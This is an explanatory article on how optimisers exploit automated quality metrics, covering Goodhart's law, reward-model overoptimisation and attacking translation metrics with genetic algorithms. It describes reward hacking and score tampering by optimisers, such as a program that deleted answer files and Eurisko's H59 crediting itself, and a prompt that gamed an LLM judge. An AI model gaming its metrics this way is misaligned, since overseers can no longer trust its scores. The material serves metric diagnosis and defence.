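# How optimisers exploit automated quality metrics, and how to diagnose the metric

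## Automated metrics, optimisers and degenerate outputs

An automated metric is a program or model that gives an output a numerical score without a person reading it. Researchers use metrics to score translations, chemists use them to rank candidate molecules, and programmers use test suites to grade code. Each metric is a proxy for a target quality that its users care about, such as whether a translation is right, a molecule works or a program does its job. The score fails to match the target quality often enough that anyone who builds a metric has to plan for it, especially when a computer is searching for high-scoring outputs.

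A metric already differs somewhat from what it is meant to measure before any optimiser begins its search. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) retells a case from medicine in which researchers looked for the entries in a patient's record that best predict a stroke. Several of the strongest predictors made no sense as risk factors, among them accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies. The data showed who had gone to a doctor, had the right tests and ended up with a certain billing code, rather than who had had a stroke, so the model was largely picking out people who use a lot of health care. The billing code measured access to medicine along with illness, even though nobody was gaming it.

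People put up with such gaps because reading outputs is slow and expensive. A search that scores 100 candidates in each of 200 rounds needs 20,000 scores. At three minutes each, a human reader would need 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. Laboratory biologists face the same trade-off when they breed proteins for practical uses. Lehman, Clune and colleagues point out in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that selecting for exactly the desired property is often difficult and time-consuming, so experimenters select for a stand-in that is easier to measure and hope that the property follows.

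Institutions also adopt metrics because they have so much work to assess. According to Thomas and Uminsky, at least 22 American states were using essay-grading software that relied mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and subject-verb agreement. Good essays tend to score well on these features, but so does computer-generated gibberish with enough sophisticated words. Such an essay is a degenerate output, meaning one with a high score and little or no target quality. A student is unlikely to write one by accident, but a procedure that searches for high scores may well produce one.

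### How optimisers use a score

An optimiser is any procedure that changes or selects outputs to raise a score. Optimisation pressure is how far the search has pushed towards high scores, and its natural unit depends on the optimiser. Four kinds of optimiser matter most here.

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates and scores each one with a metric called the fitness function. High scorers get more offspring than low scorers (selection). The algorithm makes each child by combining parts of two parents (crossover) and adding small random changes (mutation), then repeats the cycle with the children. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a legged robot whose fitness function is the distance it walks before it falls. The controllers that take the robot farthest become the parents of the next generation, in the hope that some of their offspring will take it farther still.

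In reinforcement learning, the model generates an output, the metric scores it, and the training procedure uses that score, called the reward, to adjust the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over thousands of rounds, a pattern that was rare in the starting model can become its usual behaviour if it reliably receives a high reward. Researchers measure the optimisation pressure by the number of training steps or by how much the model has changed since training began.

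Best-of-n selection involves no training. A program draws n candidates from a model, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. The optimisation pressure increases with n. Suppose one output in a thousand is worthless but scores higher than any good output can. With the same model and metric, the chance of selecting a worthless output is about 1 per cent with ten candidates, nearly 10 per cent with a hundred and 63 per cent with a thousand.

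Search over prompts also leaves the model unchanged and varies its instructions. A program, often a language model, proposes a new wording, runs the model with it on a set of sample tasks, averages the scores and keeps the wording if the average has gone up. If the metric favours long answers, for example, the search will keep wordings that produce them, even if nobody intended to select for length.

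These procedures can exploit a metric's flaws without intent or any description of those flaws. The optimiser receives only a score, so a point gained through an error in the metric counts as much as a point gained through better work. Once random variation produces an output that benefits from the error, selection favours it. We can expect this fairly often because, according to Lehman and colleagues, a behaviour that exploits a loophole in a measure is frequently simpler to evolve than the one the experimenter had in mind.

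### Cases from digital evolution

The best-known examples come from digital evolution, which runs evolutionary processes on computers. In 2020, Lehman and colleagues published 32 first-hand accounts from researchers, some of events in the 1990s.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to travel across the ground. Their bodies were connected blocks, with simple neural networks driving the joints. He scored each creature by its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, which converted their height into speed, and some added a somersault to travel farther. To prevent this, each simulation had to begin with a settling period, so that a creature used up the energy stored in its initial stance before scoring began.

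Peter Krcah later evolved virtual creatures to jump, and when he fixed one flaw in his fitness function, the new version had another. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some of the winners were static towers that never moved. To exclude these, he switched to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had started out lowest. Some very tall creatures then appeared to jump nearly ten times higher than earlier ones. When he watched them, he saw that they were falling over. Each had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and as it toppled, the foot of the pole swung up into the air.

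GenProg is a program that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to the code, using the number of tests a candidate passes as its fitness function. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a correct answer in a text file. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, though they were plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave full marks when it found no file to compare against. The missing files also gave perfect scores to the other candidates running alongside it.

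In 1997, Robert Feldt was searching for software that would bring aircraft landing on a carrier to a smooth stop by adjusting the pressure on a cable. The score penalised mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, which made him suspicious. The simulator stored each force in a limited amount of memory, and a number too large to fit rolled over to zero. A controller could therefore get a perfect score by applying a force so large that it registered as zero, though such a force would have wrecked the aircraft.

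An older example from outside evolutionary computing is Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat built at Stanford to discover new concepts and new heuristics, or rules of thumb for guiding further discovery. Each concept and heuristic had a numerical Worth, up to 1,000, that rose or fell with its apparent usefulness. The program also recorded where its concepts came from. George Johnson's article *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* describes how every concept at first carried Lenat's name, and how more and more came to carry the name of the heuristic that had produced them. One of the first heuristics the program synthesised, H59, soon climbed to a Worth of nearly 999. Lenat recalls in his 1983 paper, *EURISKO*, that he and his colleagues examined it with some excitement but could not see what it was doing so well. H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a new conjecture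 with high worth appeared.

H59 and the candidate that deleted the answer files both changed the records from which their scores were calculated. The falling creatures scored well through strange behaviour without altering the scoring, so Sims could fix his fitness function. Lenat found H59's sort of exploit particularly hard to prevent, because Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually put a small part of the program out of their reach.

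The collection does not show how often optimisers exploit metrics. Its organisers wrote to mailing lists in the field, received 90 submissions and chose what they call the "greatest hits". Nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd occurred. Amusing failures also make better stories than dull ones, which inflates their apparent frequency. However, researchers can report only the exploits they noticed, and journals expect an account of the final successful experiment, so many faults were fixed without being published. Lehman and colleagues think that a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they did select is likely the most common way in which digital evolution surprises people. This is their judgement as experienced practitioners, and they propose a survey to measure how common such surprises are. The anecdotes do show that very simple algorithms, with no model of the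 metric, can find errors in physics simulators, test suites and file handling that the developers did not know about.

The same collection also shows that a surprising score can be correct, which is a reason to inspect the output before discarding it. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a solution to a signal-routing problem, but the solution seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters assumed there was a bug in the scoring, but the solution passed when they tested it on every possible case. It legitimately used the order in which the logic engine evaluated rules.

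### Goodhart's law and related terms

The usual name for all this, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had moved steadily with it. Thomas and Uminsky write that in most cases the relationship broke down once the measure became a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart drew the general lesson in a paper for a volume that grew out of a July 1975 conference in Sydney, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the volume in 1976, identifies that paper as the first reference to the law.

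The American social scientist Donald Campbell had arguably made this point earlier. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. A standard illustration is the Soviet nail factory, which made the largest nails when planners measured output by weight and the smallest when they measured it by number.

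Most people now know Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 article *‘Improving ratings’* was about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is stronger than Goodhart's. He wrote of a tendency under pressure, while her wording suggests that the measure fails as soon as anyone aims at it. Goodhart's weaker version is more useful for someone working with an automated metric, because it allows for a metric that works well under light pressure and badly under heavy pressure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They add that the importance of such effects depends on how much optimising power is applied to the proxy.

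Reward hacking, a narrower term used mostly in reinforcement learning, means raising the score by exploiting errors in the metric instead of doing the task better. Thomas and Uminsky mention a reimplementation of the Go program AlphaGo in which the computer player learned to pass forever if passing was an allowed move. Specification gaming means nearly the same thing, but emphasises that the output follows the instructions literally and misses their purpose. Overfitting is an older term from statistics for a model that fits the accidents of its training sample and so does worse on new cases. It has the same structure, with the training score as the metric and performance on new cases as the target quality, but the remedy differs. More data of the same kind usually reduces overfitting, but more essays would not fix a grader that measures vocabulary when its users want to assess thought.

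### The order of work

The practitioner first defines the target quality specifically enough that two people reading the same output would mostly agree on whether it has that quality. The practitioner then builds the metric, preferably from sub-scores, which are separate measurements that remain visible beside the total, and attacks it before relying on it. A genetic algorithm that needs little compute is enough for this attack, which applies the "adversarial mindset" that Lehman and colleagues recommend. During the real optimisation, the practitioner also tracks a control score, a second measurement of the same quality that is hidden from the optimiser, to detect when the metric keeps rising but the quality does not. People read a chosen sample of outputs throughout, including those with the highest scores and those on which the two measurements disagree most. When they find a degenerate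 output, the practitioner begins metric diagnosis, which means working out which part of the metric gave the wrong score, on which outputs, and why. The practitioner repairs the metric only after this diagnosis, then tests it against the old exploits and attacks it again, because a corrected metric can have a new flaw that an optimiser can exploit, as Krcah found with his jumping creatures.

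## Why score and quality separate under search

Before starting a run, a practitioner would like to know how far a search can push the score before the outputs stop getting better. That depends mostly on the metric's errors: how large the rare ones are, and which outputs they fall on. Let M be the score of an output and G its target quality, measured on the same scale. Then

M = G + error

where the error is everything that moves the score without improving the output, such as measurement noise, a requirement that the metric leaves out or a bug in the scoring code. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from this model and ask what happens to G when somebody keeps only the outputs with the highest M.

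### The best of 100 candidates

Suppose that quality and error are independent, and that each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The score, their sum, then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Because quality and error have equal variance, each contributes half of that on average, or about 1.77.

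A random candidate has an expected quality of 0, and a perfect metric would have found a candidate at 2.51, so searching with the flawed metric still achieves 71 per cent of the possible gain. When quality and error are both normally distributed, that percentage always equals the correlation between score and quality, which is 0.71 here. Expected quality keeps rising as the search considers more candidates, although the score always overstates the gain by a factor of two. With 10,000 candidates, the expected top score is 5.45 and the expected quality is 2.72.

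*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general formula. On average, the fraction of a high score's excess over the mean that reflects real quality is Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)), where G is quality. If the error has a third of the variance of quality, three quarters of the excess is real. The formula also holds approximately for other error distributions, provided the errors all stay within a narrow range.

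### When the error has a heavy tail

The next case changes only the shape of the error, making its density proportional to 1/(1 + x²)². The mean is still 0 and the variance 1, so the correlation between score and quality is again 0.71. But this distribution is heavy-tailed, which means that extreme errors are much more common. The error exceeds 5 about once in 620 outputs, compared with about once in 3.5 million for a normal error. The table gives the expected score and quality of the winner under each kind of error.

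| Candidates | Top score, normal error | Quality, normal error | Top score, heavy-tailed error | Quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.14 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.24 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.32 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 17.5 | 0.28 |

With ten candidates, the two metrics are equally useful. With 100, the winner under the heavy-tailed metric is chosen mostly for its error, which accounts for about 3 of its 4.24 points. With 10,000, the winner has a very high score but is hardly better than a random output. A very high score requires either exceptional quality or an exceptional error, and under this metric the exceptional error is far more common. A quality of 10 practically never occurs, while an error of 10 or more occurs about once in 4,800 outputs. A validation study that reported only the correlation on ordinary outputs would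 not distinguish the two metrics.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove several results of this kind by looking at the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring fraction of outputs. They distinguish a weak Goodhart effect, in which further optimisation of the metric is useless for the goal, from a strong one, in which it harms the goal. In their simplest case, quality lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution. The effect is weak because quality improves at first, then levels off while the score keeps rising.

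The effect becomes strong when the error follows a power law, where the chance of an error above x shrinks only as a power of x. A poor output needs a larger error than a good one to clear a very high score threshold, and the average amount by which a power-law error exceeds the minimum needed grows in proportion to that minimum. Among outputs that clear the threshold, poor ones therefore score higher on average than good ones. The correlation between score and quality in that group becomes negative, and expected quality falls back towards the average of unselected outputs.

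El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough warning from this case. If the ordinary correlation between score and quality is ρ, keeping a top fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.9 then justifies keeping only about the top half, and a correlation of 0.99 the top 14 per cent. Keeping the top 1 per cent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The limits are far looser with normally distributed error. By their approximation, at a correlation of 0.99, score and quality stay clearly correlated down to about the top one in 50 billion.

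The warning is too pessimistic when quality has a heavier tail than the error. The correlation between score and quality among the top scorers then approaches 1, because an extreme score is more likely to come from extreme quality. Even when the error had the heavier tail, in one of the paper's examples with power laws for both, the effect was strong only at about one output in four million.

### When the error depends on quality

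If the error is independent of quality, selecting by score does no worse on average than picking at random. A better output is at least as likely as a worse one to clear any threshold, so the outputs that clear it are on average at least as good as the whole pool. Search can do worse than chance only if large errors fall on bad outputs in particular, as they do with degenerate outputs. For example, deleting the answer files earned the repair program full marks and also made it worthless.

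El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of quality, but its tail is heaviest for the worst outputs. As the threshold rises, expected quality falls without limit. They also simulate a system that recommends content to a user, with a metric that underestimates how far past recommendations will shift the user's tastes. Score and quality had a correlation of 0.8 across the algorithms tried. Yet of 100,000 algorithms, the one with the highest score had a true value of 986, while the best had a true value of 56,539. The simulation is too simple to support conclusions about real recommenders, but many people who validate metrics would find a correlation of 0.8 reassuring.

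Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. When quality and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the expected quality above a high threshold m is approximately m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c). With a = b = 1 and c = 0 this gives m/2, the half found above. They prove that whenever quality varies more than error, quality keeps rising even though its correlation with the score among top outputs fades to zero, which they call benign Goodhart. A weak correlation among the best outputs therefore doesn't show that selection has stopped improving quality. The formula also implies that quality falls only if a + c is negative, which would mean that the metric correlates negatively with quality even before selection, and validation would reveal that.

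In their other case, quality follows an exponential distribution, and the error follows a power law and tends to be larger where quality is lower. As the threshold rises, expected quality falls towards its minimum, which meets their stricter definition of a strong effect. This happens faster when the error's tail is lighter. If the chance of a large error falls as the cube of its size, doubling the threshold cuts expected quality to a quarter. If it falls as the fifth power, doubling the threshold cuts expected quality to a sixteenth. In this construction, a large error of a given size is evidence of worse quality when the tail is lighter. A practitioner therefore has to check both the error's tail and which outputs receive the large errors.

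### Four types of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the ways in which a score can come apart from quality into four types.

- Regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for error. Height helps in basketball, but *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a post that sets out the same four types, points out that a random seven-footer would probably not play as well as the best player, who is 6 feet 3 inches.
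- Extremal: the search leaves the range in which score and quality went together. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: score and quality go together for some reason other than the score's effect on quality, so raising the score directly does nothing. Colonoscopies helped to predict strokes in the medical records described earlier, but cancelling them would not prevent any.
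- Adversarial: someone with a different goal manipulates the metric. Aspiring players may lie about their height.

The example with normal errors is purely regressional, which is the easiest type to handle. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends using Bayes' rule, which here means shrinking each score towards the average according to how noisy it is. Shrinking corrects the forecast without changing the ranking if every score is equally noisy, but it can change which output ranks first if some scores are noisier than others. For example, an output that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 has an expected quality of 1.5, while one that scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected quality of 2, so the output with the lower score is the better choice.

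Extremal effects are harder to foresee because they involve a sharp change in behaviour outside the measured range. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with answer length. If longer answers are always better in the data used to build a metric, the metric may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Length can also produce a causal effect. If informative answers just happen to be long, a search that pads its answers raises the score without adding information. Adding longer examples to the data could correct the extremal effect by showing where length stops helping, but padding calls for a metric that measures information more directly.

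A current dispute over how to limit AI development gives an example of the adversarial type. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as a shared yardstick. Developers would agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

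One way score and quality separate is gaming. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, Kaplan argues that a developer could change its training methods so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker, and so escape the limit with almost no downside. Two days earlier, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) had given a deliberately crude example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to text that contains a Z. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but they might have more trouble with a developer who switches to a different training objective, because it may be unclear whether that counts as gaming.

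Loss also mismeasures capability when nobody is gaming it, because it reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses whatever reinforcement learning adds later. 凤凰网科技 reports figures from Kaplan in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. A limit on loss alone would therefore push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure. A metric can be sound when researchers use it to forecast a model's strength, since they have no reason to distort it, but fail as a limit on companies, which do have a reason.

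### Curves from experiments

The best-known measurements of how quality changes under optimisation pressure come from Gao and colleagues, who studied reward models. A reward model is a language model trained on comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer, and developers use its score to train other models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the team replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller reward models on 90 per cent of those labels, optimised answers against these models, and tracked the gold score as a stand-in for quality.

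They measured optimisation pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the outputs after optimisation with those of the starting model. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these formulas:

- best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

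The constant α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly the errors catch up. Both have to be fitted for each reward model. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1), and quality is back where it started at e ≈ 2.7 times that distance. (The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.)

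Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it in an experiment with up to 60,000, which it also fit. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so quality held up for longer, and more training data also helped. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Making the optimised model larger had less effect than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started at a higher level, but quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

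The four types help explain the two constants. Regressional effects reduce the slope, so they show up in α, but on their own they could never make quality decline. Gao and colleagues think extremal effects caused most of the decline, as the answers moved away from those the reward model was trained on. They did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were too weak to actively manipulate the metric, and they warned that the formulas might break down for stronger models. Models have become much stronger since 2022, so it would be unwise to apply the fitted constants to current models. A gold score from a similar model may also share errors with the metric under test, which would make the metric look safer than it is.

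Later work found that the rise and fall is common but far from universal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran many small artificial problems, such as grids to cross and random networks of states, in which they could compute the true reward exactly. For each problem they drew a true reward at random and mixed it with a second random reward in different proportions to make flawed metrics. They then increased the optimisation pressure and recorded the normalised drop height, which is the highest true reward reached at any pressure minus the true reward at full pressure, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible policy to 1 for the best. (Their printed formula subtracts in the other order, so a drop comes out negative.) They found a drop in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 data points.

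That figure is not the failure rate of real metrics, because nobody designs a metric by mixing the right reward with a random one, and real problems have far more states for a search to explore. Karwowski and colleagues' geometric explanation is likely to stay useful for longer. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, which makes it a point in a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction, and training moves the point as far as it can in that direction. In the interior, raising the metric also raises the true reward if their directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Once the point reaches a face, it can only slide along it, and the slide that raises the metric may lower the true reward. The faces are the limits of what a policy can do, so those limits partly determine when further optimisation starts to lower the true reward.

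Some metric errors do no harm, however strongly the search optimises. If a metric adds the same constant to every score, the ranking stays the same and the search picks the same outputs. Best-of-n selection is also unaffected by any distortion that preserves the order of the outputs. Wahi (2026) gives the constant error as an example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, and summarises work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on selection among sampled outputs. They describe four ways quality can change as selection strengthens: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical calculations suggest another, in which quality rises, falls and then rises to a new high, but they have not proved it and warn that the computations may be unreliable. Practitioners therefore cannot assume that an early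 rise or fall in quality will continue.

### How far best-of-n can move a model

For best-of-n, the KL divergence has a simple upper bound: log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. To see where it comes from, rank all of a model's possible outputs by score and give each a position u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n draws has probability density n·u^(n − 1), which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities, taken over the selected outputs:

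average of log(n·u^(n − 1)) = log n + (n − 1) × average of log u = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/n for the best of n draws. Tied scores reduce the divergence, so the formula is in general an upper bound, a result Wahi credits to Beirami and colleagues (2025). For n = 100 it gives 4.605 − 0.990, or about 3.6 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). For n = 1,000 it gives 5.9 nats, and for n = 60,000 about 10.

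Because of this slow growth, a decline may only appear in a large search. Suppose best-of-n follows the formula above and quality peaks at n = 100, where the KL divergence is 3.6 nats. Quality would return to its starting level at four times that divergence, which takes about 5 million candidates. Reinforcement learning moves much farther from the starting model, because each step changes a model that earlier steps have already changed. Without a penalty for this movement, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

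Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare optimisation methods. Some of the divergence in training comes from changes that affect neither score nor quality. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n to improve quality by the same amount, and also to reduce it by the same amount. At equal reward model scores, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak in quality.

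A bound on the divergence also gives only a weak guarantee. Wahi shows that, for any method whose errors all lie within an interval of width W, the average error can change by at most W × √(KL/2). With two candidates, this limit is 0.31W. With 20 or more, it exceeds W, which is already the most the average error could change. For best-of-n, it is more useful to know that selection can multiply the probability of any given output by at most n. With 100 candidates, a fault that appears in one in a million outputs can appear in at most one in 10,000 selected outputs.

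### Weights, selection and prompts

The distance an optimisation method can move the model does not determine how much it can exploit a metric, so reinforcement learning is not necessarily more dangerous than best-of-n selection or prompt search just because it changes the weights. Wahi shows this with a small counterexample. A model produces three outputs with equal probability. All are worthless, but the metric gives the second one a score of 1 and the others 0. One method can leave the model alone or shift the probabilities to 70, 15 and 15 per cent, which is a KL divergence of 0.280. Another can leave it alone or shift them to 33, 40 and 27 per cent, a divergence of 0.013. The first method can move the model much further, but it can overstate quality by at most 0.33, because its only shift makes the overrated output less likely. The other method can overstate quality by 0.40.

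A second calculation compares the three ways of optimising against the same metric. The model has five possible outputs, and the two metrics have their main flaws in different places.

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Score, rare flaw | Score, common flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
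| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The starting model has an average quality of 0.31. When the flaw affects rare outputs, best-of-n first raises quality to 0.68, at about eight candidates. It then increasingly selects outputs d and e, and by 100 candidates quality falls to 0.29, slightly worse than with no selection. A method that can shift probability freely, which represents weight training, peaks at 0.67 and ends at 0.40. A restricted method, which represents prompts, ends at 0.60 because its limited range keeps it from concentrating on output e.

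When the flaw is on the most common output, the restriction no longer protects against it. Best-of-n and the flexible method get worse from the start, and the best of ten candidates is output a in 99.9 per cent of cases. The restricted method ends with a score of 0.87 and a quality of about 0.04. These are exact calculations on invented numbers, and real prompts need not behave like the restricted method, but they show that moving the flaw can by itself change how the methods rank by risk. If one method can produce every behaviour that another can, its worst possible overstatement is always at least as large, though a search over the larger set may never find that worst case.

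The length of a prompt edit is also a poor guide to its effect. A reviewer can read every change, but a single line can change a model's behaviour completely and a long addition may do almost nothing. Wahi reports a production case in which a new prompt raised the share of answers whose reasoning passed an LLM judge from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge favoured, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before. In the terms used above, this was a weak effect, because the score rose while quality stayed the same.

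### Estimating the limit before a run

A practitioner can apply much of this to a few hundred outputs from the starting model. After people rate the outputs carefully, the practitioner puts the ratings and scores on one scale and subtracts each rating from its score to get the error. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest of 300 should lie about three standard deviations from the average. An error at six or eight standard deviations suggests a heavy tail, in which case the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates may well be worse than the highest-scoring of 100. If the large positive errors fall on outputs that people rated poorly, a search can end up below its starting quality.

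A small sample cannot rule out rare flaws. If 300 rated outputs contain no degenerate output, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, if degenerate outputs outscore all good ones, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates would be degenerate 63 per cent of the time. To bring that below 5 per cent, the practitioner would have to rate about 5,800 outputs without finding a degenerate one, or choose from five candidates instead of 100. Deliberately searching for flaws usually takes less work than rating thousands of ordinary outputs.

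No such calculation gives a safe number of steps for reinforcement learning. The starting rate affects which flaw a policy finds first, but the rate changes during training. A control score gives a practical estimate of the gap during the run.

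## Attacking a metric with a genetic algorithm

A practitioner can look for a metric's flaws by using a genetic algorithm to optimise outputs against it and then reading the best-scoring ones. The search uses only the metric's scores, so it requires no access to the metric's code or weights and no guess about what kind of flaw it has. Chemists use the same kind of search to design molecules, and GenProg used it to repair programs, but here the outputs are useful only for what they reveal about the metric.

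Jon and Bojar (2023), in *Breeding Machine Translations*, evolved English translations of Czech news sentences to raise their scores on four metrics. Two of these, BLEU and ChrF, compare a translation with a human one (the reference). BLEU counts the short word sequences they share and penalises translations that are too short, while ChrF counts shared character sequences. The other two metrics are 2020 versions of COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. The reference-based version scores a translation using both the Czech source and the reference. The reference-free version uses only the source, so it also works on text that no human has translated. On ordinary translations, the two versions agree with human ratings about equally well.

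### One generation, step by step

Jon and Bojar started by generating 40 translations of each sentence with an ordinary translation model. Twenty were the top results of a beam search, which looks for the translations with the highest probability under the model, and the other 20 were random samples. They copied each translation 50 times to get a population of 2,000.

The algorithm stores a translation as a list of genes, with one gene for each token (roughly, a word or punctuation mark). Swapping parts between translations is simplest if all lists have the same length, so Jon and Bojar put an empty string after every token and added more to the end of each list. "The cat sat" becomes "The", empty, "cat", empty, "sat", empty. The algorithm can then insert a word by filling an empty slot or delete one by emptying a full slot. Empty slots do not affect the score.

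Each generation then has four steps:

1. The fitness function scores all 2,000 translations.
2. For each translation, the algorithm picks two others at random, and the highest-scoring of the three becomes a parent. The best translation wins about three of these tournaments on average, so a useful new word can spread through most of the population in about ten generations.
3. The algorithm takes the parents in pairs. With probability 0.1, it cuts both lists at the same random position and swaps the ends. Otherwise the pair passes on unchanged.
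4. Each token has a probability of one over the length of the list of changing into a random token from a fixed vocabulary. The probability that a slot gains or loses a word is a tenth of that.

At least half the slots are empty, so these rates produce at most about one replaced word for every two children. Roughly half the children are exact copies of a parent. The children form the next population, and the cycle runs for 300 generations, or 600,000 scores per sentence. Because this takes so much computation, Jon and Bojar used only the first 150 sentences of their test set.

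### Objective metrics and held-out metrics

A rising score could mean better translations or a successful exploit. To tell these apart, Jon and Bojar compared the objective metric, which the algorithm tries to raise, with held-out metrics, which served as controls. The held-out metric they trusted most was UniTE, a neural metric built by a different team than COMET's and recent enough for its developers to have addressed some known flaws.

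The table compares best-of-n selection on the 40 starting translations, which was tried first, with two runs of the genetic algorithm against reference-free COMET.

| How the translation was chosen | Reference-free COMET | UniTE | ChrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model's own first choice | 0.244 | 0.300 | 56.6 | 30.1 |
| Best of 40 by reference-free COMET | 0.384 | 0.327 | 55.7 | 29.5 |
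| Genetic algorithm, words from the candidates and a dictionary | 0.555 | 0.032 | 45.5 | 13.2 |
| Genetic algorithm, any word from an English word list | 0.551 | −0.326 | 46.0 | 16.7 |

Choosing the best of 40 translations raised reference-free COMET from 0.244 to 0.384, while ChrF and BLEU fell slightly. Jon and Bojar take this as a sign that the metric is unsuitable for choosing translations, but the evidence was still mixed because UniTE rose. The genetic algorithm gave clear evidence against the metric, roughly halving BLEU and pushing UniTE far below its starting value. Someone who had tested only best-of-40 selection might reasonably have kept the metric.

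BLEU and ChrF were also easy to exploit when the fitness function used the human reference. The algorithm raised ChrF to 87.1, compared with 65.4 for the best of 40, while UniTE fell to −0.08. Reference-based COMET was much harder to exploit. Its score rose from 0.500 to 0.897, and UniTE also rose, from 0.300 to 0.588.

Part of that improvement came from using the reference translation in the fitness function, which pulled translations towards the same reference that UniTE compares them with. When Jon and Bojar replaced the reference with the model's other translations, the search reached a UniTE score of only 0.336, slightly less than the 0.341 they got by choosing among the original 40 translations with the same fitness metric.

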